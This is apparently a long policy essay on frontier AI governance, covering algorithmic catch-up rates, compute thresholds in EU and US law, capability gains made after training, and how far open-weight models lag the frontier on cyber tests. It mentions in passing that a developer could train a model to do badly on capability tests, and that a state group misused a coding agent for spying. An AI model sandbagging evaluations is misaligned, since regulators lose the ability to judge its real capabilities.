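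Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result was mostly due to Grok 3 and one very large Llama model. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. He kept two others, that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on such tests, and that newer models do more reasoning before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. But he agreed that threefold is too low for this purpose. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and the discussion beneath it, the two men forecast similar falls in the compute required for one level of capability over the year to September 2026, one 20-fold and the other 13-fold.

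The phrase "for this purpose" matters because MIRI's figure measures catch-up, meaning how fast it gets cheaper to repeat what someone has already done. Better algorithms also raise the best achievable performance, but perhaps more slowly. A follower can learn from a stronger model's outputs and knows that the goal is attainable, while the leader has neither advantage. Epoch AI similarly notes that distillation makes it cheaper to match an existing model but cannot by itself produce a better one.

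The catch-up rate is the right one for the lag formula, but using it exposes a weakness in Pilz and colleagues' model, which applies the same efficiency function to leaders and followers. If the compute needed to repeat old results falls 20-fold in a year while the leader's own compute becomes only five times more productive, the access effect exceeds the performance effect. The leader would still reach new capabilities first, but followers would catch up sooner.

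Estimates that agree don't always support each other either, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is true of three studies that all found costs halving every six to eight months. Two measured the cost of training, while the third measured the cost of running a model, which the essay says fell mostly because companies distilled large models into small ones.

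Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author warns that these numbers are rough and could easily change. If we put that interval into the formula, together with the usual improvement in chips, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is between six months and just over two years behind. A government relying on this lag should plan for the short end, because preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early.

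### Whether small developers gain as much

Even if every developer read the same research on the same day, a new method might be more useful to those with more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training many small language models, the largest with 29 million parameters.

They first removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most features saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that a model with all the features would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Many small inventions therefore could not explain a 22,000-fold improvement.

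Next, Gundlach and colleagues compared the efficiency of the transformer and the LSTM as the models grew. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest standard of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gave a factor of about 350. The savings from a second change also grew with scale. In 2022 developers learned that they had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting this saved more compute in larger runs. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

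Gundlach and colleagues estimate that from 2012 to 2023, new algorithms increased training efficiency about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, for a developer who kept up with the growth of the largest training runs. A developer who kept training with only 10^16 FLOP would have gained about 20-fold. Chips alone improved about 32-fold in a decade. The researchers conclude that larger developers gain more from new algorithms, which contradicts the assumption that all developers benefit equally and favours the leader.

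The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stop at around 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating across about five more orders of magnitude. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs carefully, and better settings might narrow the gap, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test improvements in training data, and their study ends before models trained to reason became widespread.

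A greater benefit for large developers does not necessarily make followers wait longer. A small group's own models improve slowly, but a follower repeating something the leader did at large scale gets the large savings available at that level of performance. The more worrying finding for followers is that the savings came from two events that will not happen again. One was the switch to transformers, which everyone now uses. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. These models appear to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency every year as they grow when compared with an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

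A growth rate measured from 2012 includes the gains from the transformer, which today's leaders already have, so it may be a poor guide to how fast a follower can catch up now. If algorithms stopped improving and only chips got better, a follower with a tenth of the budget would need more than six years to catch up. MIRI's data suggest that no such slowdown has happened. Costs fell steeply across the models it compared, which date from 2023 to 2025, well after the transformer became standard. Better training data are a likely reason. Epoch AI's article argues that they account for much of what people have called algorithmic progress, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

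That could restore the leaders' advantage in another way, because data that cost billions to collect are not equally available to all. Pilz and colleagues note that one developer's control of high-quality data could shift the advantage considerably. But data that a leading model generates leak out with every answer it gives.

### Ceilings and diminishing returns

A lead in compute matters only while more compute makes a model more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, and further progress is worth very little. A practical limit may come sooner than the technical one. If a voice-controlled device responds only to a fixed set of commands, recognising rare words more accurately won't make it more useful. Once a task reaches either limit, the performance effect disappears but the access effect continues, so followers gradually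 catch up.

Pilz and colleagues cite work suggesting that most applications are still far from any technical ceiling. Even when a general-purpose model reaches a ceiling on one task, it may still improve at others, so the leader may still be the first to reach a new capability. The leader can also run many more copies of its model than a follower can, which helps when searching a large amount of software for flaws. But on a task that has reached its ceiling, the leader's copies are no cleverer than an attacker's. A ceiling therefore reduces the leader's superiority in old capabilities, but the leader can still get early warning of new ones.

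Diminishing returns do something similar without any fixed limit. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they will eventually make a large lead in spending almost worthless. They start from a published scaling law for language models, in which the prediction error, or loss, L, depends on training compute, C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the error of 1.7. The rest shrinks as C grows, but each reduction takes much more compute than the one before.

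They then compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000, with a leader who starts at the same point and raises spending 3.57-fold every year. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for both of them. After t years the difference in loss is

1070 × [(3.92^t × C_0)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C_0)^(−0.155)]

where C_0 is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, 3.92 is the combined yearly gain from chips and algorithms, and 14 is that gain multiplied by the leader's growth in spending. At first the gap widens, because the leader pulls ahead. Then both terms in the brackets head towards zero and the gap closes, although the leader's spending is still growing exponentially. With these numbers the gap peaks after a little over three years. An older scaling law with a smaller exponent delays the peak to about ten years but doesn't prevent it.

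This finding is compatible with the claim that leaders can stay ahead, because the two arguments measure the lead differently. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson measure it in loss and do not calculate the delay in time, though their figures imply it. At the peak, the gap in loss is about 0.20, and the meek developer needs another 3.1 years to match the leader's current model. By year ten the gap has fallen to 0.09, but the meek developer needs 9.3 years to close it. The delay grows because a small improvement near the flat end of the curve takes an enormous amount of compute, and a developer on a fixed budget has to wait for efficiency gains to supply it.

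If a dangerous capability appears at a particular level of loss, diminishing returns don't shorten the time before a small developer can train a model that has it. Diminishing returns matter more for defence, which depends on the leader's model being noticeably better than the attacker's. The long delay applies only to developers who train a model from scratch. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson find that people who only want to run a model catch up far sooner. When the cost of running a model falls tenfold, a user can afford to run one ten times larger, which takes about 100 times as much compute to train.

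Loss may also be a poor measure of how far apart two models are in practice. It is an average over ordinary text, most of which is easy to predict, so a rare skill such as arithmetic hardly affects it. Long tasks also magnify small differences. If one model completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, the first will complete 50 steps in a row about 60 per cent of the time and the second about 8 per cent. In the calculations of Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task needs several correct answers in a row.

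Their model assumes that training means imitating a fixed body of human writing. They are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data produced by other models, which is how developers increasingly train them. Their evidence is also mixed. On a harder version of a common knowledge test, cheap-to-run models had closed much of the gap with the best. When they instead grouped models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

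### When a small lead is enough

Even after returns have diminished, a leader can benefit from capabilities that appear abruptly at a threshold, as the ability to add three-digit numbers did in larger language models. Only the leader has such a capability until followers cross the same threshold. This advantage is temporary, because a modest gain in efficiency can take a follower just short of the threshold from having none of the capability to having all of it. Pilz and colleagues think most thresholds are actually gradual, which would give observers some sign that a follower is getting close.

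A company can also use commercial means to turn an early lead into a lasting one. Google built its chatbot, then called Bard, into its search engine and office software, and customers who depend on such a product may stay with it even when rivals offer something equally good. Early profits can pay for larger data centres or for tactics that keep competitors out. All this protects the income that pays for the leader's next training run, so it may keep R large. It does nothing to stop misuse, because a criminal looking for a capable model has no reason to stay with the leader's products.

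The best case for the value of a small lead is zero-sum competition, where only being better than the opponent counts. A trading firm that reacts a fraction of a second sooner can take the whole profit. Opposing lawyers in a lawsuit are in a similar position. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson accept that their argument is weaker here, because an opponent will search for situations that the other side handles badly. They cite research on board games in which a player with exponentially growing compute might keep extending its lead, though the advantage may shrink as both players approach perfect play.

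A small lead in capability can help defend against some kinds of misuse. When attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws, the side with the slightly better model may find each flaw first. A lead may help less in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one, so the leader could be years ahead and still have no defence.

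## How laws decide which models and developers count as frontier

The third premise of the frontier argument is that regulators can identify the models and developers that matter before harm occurs. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so lawmakers have mostly chosen compute thresholds, which attach duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

### Why lawmakers count operations

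*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this choice. Its first reason is timing, since a developer planning a large training run must know roughly how much compute it will take. The developer can calculate this in two ways.

One way to estimate training compute is from the hardware used. Nvidia's A100 chip performs at most 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At full speed, 10,000 of these chips would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over five weeks. At an average of 40 per cent of full speed, they would take about three months.

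The other way to estimate training compute is from the model's design and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the data. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion fragments. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the European Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, but it is small compared with the growth in training compute, which Heim and Koessler estimate at about fourfold a year.

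Training runs that use more compute also cost more. At the chip rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore spares most universities and start-ups. A cloud company can check how many chips a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. A developer can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because with the same algorithms that produces a worse model. Evading a threshold based on test scores is much easier, because a developer can make a capable model do badly on the test.

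The last reason is the most important and the most disputed. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. These relationships are only rough. For example, two equally capable models pose different risks if one company sells access only to hospitals it has checked and the other lets anyone download the weights. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

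They conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold deserves a closer look, which may show that it is harmless. They compare this with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform of that size isn't necessarily harmful, but a small one is unlikely to do harm on the same scale.

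The duties triggered by crossing the compute threshold should therefore be cheap to meet and easy to reverse. A developer might have to notify the government, test the model and secure its weights, then loosen security if the tests find nothing worrying. Heim and Koessler would base any more drastic measures on the test results, and they expect most of the rules in a full system of AI law not to depend on compute.

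Koessler develops the next steps with two colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold by what each one measures and what it is for:

- A *compute threshold* measures the resources that went into training. It selects models for scrutiny.
- A *capability threshold* describes something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through the making of a biological weapon. It triggers extra safety measures, or a pause.
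- A *risk threshold* states how likely a given harm may be. It would ideally settle whether those measures are enough.

Other industries already use risk thresholds. American aviation rules, for instance, require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI has no comparable accident record from which to calculate such a probability, and a company that must stay below a risk threshold has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would raise risk above that level, and base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities.

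Some people question even the use of compute as a filter. Heim and Koessler cite the researcher Sara Hooker, who doubts that compute tracks risk and warns that thresholds may soon become obsolete. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had similar doubts when he vetoed the bill SB 1047 in September 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that he asked in his veto message whether a law should look at the cost and number of computations or at a system's actual risks. A year later he signed a milder law that still uses the number of computations as a criterion.

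### Who must comply, and with what

The table summarises the main laws. The European Union's AI Act appears twice because it has two tiers.

| Law | Who must comply | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Providers of models that can do a wide range of tasks; 10^23 FLOP serves as a guide | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
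| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, and of others that the Commission designates | All of the above, plus notification, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; those with annual revenue above $500 million owe more | Transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers; the larger developers also publish a safety framework and share assessments of catastrophic risk |
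| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Published safety protocols and reports of safety incidents |

The European law is the most elaborate. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if the model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The capability standard rises as better models appear, but in practice the law relies on a fixed amount of compute. Heim and Koessler infer that the European Commission would have to keep updating the compute threshold for the two to agree. The law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but according to the Commission's *Article 51* page, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP on 27 July 2026.

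According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has exceeded the fixed threshold or will exceed it. In the same notification, the provider may argue that the model is still not among the most advanced. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end.

The other procedure lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives three reasons why such a model might pose systemic risk: many people use it, it scales easily, or someone has built it into a more capable system. The criteria for designation include the model's size, the quality of its training data and its number of users. More than 10,000 registered business users in the Union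 count as a sign of high impact.

The upper tier also covers models whose weights have been released. Providers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from the documentation duties, but not once a model counts as posing systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is lighter and mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier safety legislation in the United States and the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version. SB 53 applies a compute test to the model and a revenue test to the company. A small company that trained a very large model would have to report incidents but wouldn't have to publish a safety framework.

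The federal government set a threshold before the states did. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold for biology made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more. The order's lower threshold would also not have covered AlphaFold, which used far less compute.

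### Stronger models below the line

A fixed compute threshold worked tolerably well when it was new. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted only a handful of models on the European market above 10^25 FLOP, and they were among the best in the world. Since then, better algorithms have weakened the link between compute and capability. The following table uses estimates from Epoch AI and includes each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, differ by eight points.

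| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Range for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | 122–134 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 | 135–148 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | 143–152 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | 145–155 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | 144–154 |
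| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | 146–158 |

DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored 20 points higher. Kimi K2.5, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, used just over a quarter and scored 22 points higher. The ranges for these scores don't come close to overlapping with GPT-4's. Yet of the three, the European law presumes that only GPT-4 has the capabilities of the most advanced models, because only GPT-4 is above the 10^25 compute threshold. Changing the threshold wouldn't sort these models correctly, since any number low enough to include Kimi K2.5 would also include GPT-4.

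Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but their scores are practically the same. Better algorithms probably don't explain all of that difference. xAI may have used its compute wastefully, and Kimi K2.5, which came out half a year later, may have benefited from distillation or from tuning to standard tests. But a regulator looking for capable models needs to find them whatever the reason for their efficiency.

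The compute figures are less certain than the scores. Epoch AI labels its estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4 "likely", and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative". DeepSeek-V3.2 would cross the European threshold if the true figure were 2.4 times the estimate, and Kimi K2.5 if it were 1.7 times. Both errors would exceed the Commission's 30 per cent margin, but an outsider's estimate could easily be wrong by more than that margin. The pattern doesn't depend on one model, though. Epoch AI lists eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 with estimates from 4.0 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and all scored at least 15 points higher than GPT-4.

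### Which operations count

Whether Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold also depends on which computation the law counts. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text that one model produces to train another). California's law counts the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but does not mention synthetic data.

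Synthetic data could add substantially to a model's compute total. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per word fragment as training it. Generating text with a model the same size as the one being trained therefore adds about a third to the compute needed to train on that text. If the generating model is ten times larger, generating the text takes over three times as much compute as training on it. As a hypothetical example, if a quarter of Kimi K2.5's training text came from a model ten times its size, its total would be above 10^25 FLOP.

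This part of the count is also the hardest to check. A developer may generate far more text than it uses, or reuse the same text for several models. The recital has no rule for counting the unused text or for dividing the computation among the models.

Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the main training run, which would avoid these difficulties. That was reasonable in 2024, when fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to a model's compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. Developers have since put much more compute into teaching models to reason after the main run. A count that excludes this compute would miss a growing share of what makes a model capable, so the broader European wording now seems better, even though it is harder to apply.

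Pistillo and Villalobos describe other ways to stay under a threshold. Using distillation or starting from an existing model can save a developer up to about 90 per cent of the compute. Enlarging a small trained model and continuing to train it saves between 20 and 76 per cent. Neither the AI Act nor the executive order made clear whether to count the compute used to train the original model when that model was itself below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count the saved compute towards the threshold. That is reasonable in principle, but they admit that their figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

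Under the Commission's rule, people who modify someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that allows almost 2 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, which would cost over $1 million at the 2024 prices. The rule protects the many small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it also leaves a well-funded group considerable room to improve a model without taking on those duties.

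### Capability gained after training

Even a perfect count of training compute would miss abilities that a model gains later. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines a non-model gain as an improvement that doesn't depend on any advance in the underlying model, and describes three main kinds.

*Inference gain* comes from using more compute when the model answers. A model can reason for longer, or try many answers and keep the best. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. By that estimate, a developer who would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP could train with 10^24, well below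 both the European and the American thresholds. Neither the AI Act nor the executive order counted compute used for answering.

This exchange is too expensive for someone who wants to send a million scam messages, because the user pays the higher price for every answer. But it might suit an attacker looking for a single flaw in a bank's software, who needs only one good answer and can wait for it.

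*Systems gain* comes from what people build around the model. A program called a scaffold can let a model use tools, check its own work, or divide a task among several copies. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it for spying. Scaffolds are cheap compared with training, and anyone can copy one once its design is public.

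*Asset gain* comes from giving the model something that its developer never had. Goemans and colleagues give the example of classified data, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. A model that is bad at finding such flaws itself could become far more dangerous with that list. This example is hypothetical, since governments don't publish such experiments. But Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

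All three kinds of gain weaken both compute thresholds and pre-release tests, so Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep testing models after release. They also want firms whose systems greatly extend a model's abilities to take some responsibility for the risks. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if others shared its duties, though the paper says its proposals should supplement the rules on model developers rather than replace them.

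Improvements made after training weaken the case for compute thresholds more if they let smaller models overtake larger ones. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, but they doubt that this lets a small model overtake one trained with vastly more compute. Some of the techniques even work better on larger models. Big Sleep supports their view to some extent, because Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most striking demonstrations have used models at or near the frontier.

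If that continues, frontier models will still be the right models to watch for new dangers. But a weaker model can become capable of serious harm without overtaking the leader, and improvements outside the model can get it there without any new training for a regulator to notice.

### Four repairs

Regulators could lower the training-compute threshold, tie it to the largest training run, replace it with a capability test, or attach the duties to the developer rather than the model. The table applies the current European threshold and the first three alternatives to the six models above. The lowered threshold is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The moving threshold is one-tenth of the compute used in the largest run, which would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The capability test has a pass mark of 145 on the index. The lowered threshold and the pass mark are only illustrations.

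| Model | Present line | Lowered line | Moving line | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | in | in | out | out |
| gpt-oss-120b | out | in | out | out |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | out | in | out | in |
| Kimi K2.5 | out | in | out | in |
| Grok 4 | in | in | in | in |
| GPT-5 | in | in | in | in |

**Lowering the compute threshold** would bring in all the capable open-weight models and keep GPT-4, but it would also bring in many weaker models that used a similar amount of compute. A run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP costs less than $3 million at 2024 prices, so the rules would reach many more firms.

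The threshold would also have to keep falling to represent the same level of capability. It was 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act took effect in August 2024. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the equivalent two years later is about 10^24. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it is 10^23, which the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose at all. A training run of that size would cost about $70,000.

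Heim and Koessler recognise that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. They also recognise a reason to raise it, because better algorithms let more small firms and academics build capable models, and a higher threshold would spare them heavy duties.

Cheaper chips, unlike better algorithms, let more people afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP without changing what that model can do. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect that the drafters confused hardware efficiency with algorithmic efficiency. They also think society may become better at coping with a given capability, in which case the threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve.

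**A moving threshold** drops GPT-4 automatically and keeps the number of regulated companies small however much the industry grows. But it misses DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 by a wider margin than the present threshold does. It is therefore a reasonable way to find the models most likely to show a new capability first, but a poor way to track that capability once cheaper models have it.

It also lets one company's spending determine everyone else's duties. If a developer trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the line would rise to 10^26 and GPT-5 would fall below it, though nothing about GPT-5 had changed. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and if the true figure were a fifth as large, the moving line would fall to 10^25.

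**A capability test** sorts the six models best, because the index measures something close to what the regulator wants to know. But the pass mark of 145 lies within the range for DeepSeek-V3.2's score, so a slightly different set of questions might have excluded it. The index also measures general ability, whereas a regulator would need tests for particular dangers.

The greater difficulty is that a model can only be tested once it exists, and by then thieves may already have had a chance to steal its weights. A developer might also train its model to do badly on the test. And someone would first have to decide which of the many thousands of models to put through an expensive evaluation, which is what compute thresholds are used for now.

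California's legislators tried to combine the two in an early draft of SB 1047, which covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have kept the level of capability fixed while algorithms improved. But Pistillo and Villalobos, writing around the end of 2024, knew of no model that had used that much compute, so developers would have had no known model to compare theirs with. The legislature removed the provision before passing the bill.

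A more general version of this idea is *effective compute*, the amount of compute a model would have needed to reach its performance if algorithms had not improved since some earlier date. By this measure, Kimi K2.5 would rank far above GPT-4. However, the result depends on how performance is measured, and a regulator can't check it without learning a lot about the developer's methods. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now.

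**Rules for developers** apply to the company instead of to individual models. Goemans and colleagues call this entity governance and trace it to a 2025 proposal by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The regulator would look at how a company manages risk: who can stop a release, whether employees can report problems safely, and whether anyone reviews a new scaffold before customers get it. Such rules can cover non-model gains because they apply to whatever the company does with its models after training. They would also treat related models consistently. A rule for OpenAI could apply to both GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, although only GPT-5 is above the European threshold.

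Whether such rules would cover DeepSeek and Moonshot depends on the test for including a company. Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue test may miss a company that earns little because it gives its models away. Research spending is more relevant, but a test based on it would miss a developer that achieves a lot with a small budget. California's law applies its revenue test only to companies with a model that exceeded 10^26 operations, so it would miss an efficient developer of any size whose models all stayed within that limit.

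Goemans and colleagues add that licensing companies could protect incumbents, and that reviews of a company's procedures can become mere paperwork. They also concede that rules for companies work poorly for open-weight models. Even with excellent procedures, Moonshot could not control what someone does with a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.5.

It would probably work best to use compute to decide which developers to question before training, and tests to decide what happens afterwards. The European law already allows this. The Commission could designate Kimi K2.5 as subject to the extra duties if it judged the model's capabilities equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it could release a model like GPT-4 from those duties if the provider asked. But the automatic rule applies as soon as a developer knows that its model will cross the compute threshold, while designation requires the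 Commission to gather evidence and reach a decision. By then, thousands of people may have downloaded an open-weight model.

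## How quickly frontier capabilities reach cheaper and open models

Whether a regulator can act before people download a dangerous model depends on the lag between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it appears in a given class of cheaper or open-weight models. Recent estimates of the lag for open-weight models range from three to ten months, largely because they measure different things.

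### What the lag measures

Choose a test and a score on it, x. Call the date on which any model first reached that score t_F(x), and the date on which a model in class K first reached it t_K(x). Then

lag = t_K(x) − t_F(x)

The answer depends on the class, the test and the score.

A rival with a closed model may need only weeks to match a frontier model, while open-weight models usually take months. Models that fit on a single gaming card are also open-weight, so they reach a given score no sooner than the first open-weight model does. A group that has to train its own model waits longest. By the lag formula given earlier, a group with a thousandth of the leader's budget needs between 1.6 and 4.8 years.

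The measured lag depends on the test, and some tests can show no lag at all. In April 2026 Anthropic publicised a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview had found in the operating system FreeBSD. The security company AISLE then gave the faulty code to eight other models, and all eight spotted the flaw, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. One was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI had released eight months before Mythos Preview, so this test showed no lag for open-weight models. But AISLE had already picked out the right code, which is much of the work of finding a flaw. The attack also had to fit more than 1,000 bytes of instructions into a space of about 304. Mythos Preview did this by splitting them across 15 network requests. None of the eight models proposed that method, though AISLE's researchers thought some of their alternatives would work.

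The security company Semgrep found a similar split. It tested how well models detect a common flaw in which a program fails to check whether users are allowed to see the records they request. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 39 per cent, and the best Claude model scored 37. Yet Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media (*More Mythos-like models are coming*) that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing working code to exploit a suspected flaw.

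The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test beforehand. In about 110 cases across 17 benchmarks where an open model reached a closed model's earlier score, it did so roughly 8 to 10 months later on private tests and 4 to 6 months later on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on its questions. Some of the difference may also come from hosting problems. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is.

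Researchers also measure the lag from different starting dates. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026, just above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, the model K2.6 matched, and five months if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, when the frontier had clearly moved past K2.6's score. The first method suits a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare, since it can start preparing as soon as the capability appears.

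### The main estimates

The most detailed study of a dangerous capability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The study compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of hacking test.

One test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web page or breaking a code. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, and eight need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude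 Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier. AISI's headline lag of "4 to 7 months" therefore describes the better of the two open models. AISI puts less weight on this test because it has few like it, and a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

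The open models were also cheaper to run. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, the cost per task was $0.28 and $12.50 respectively.

Epoch AI found that, between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the frontier in general ability. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the scores. If its estimated score has to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months. Epoch AI warns that even six months may understate the gap, since open models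 tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

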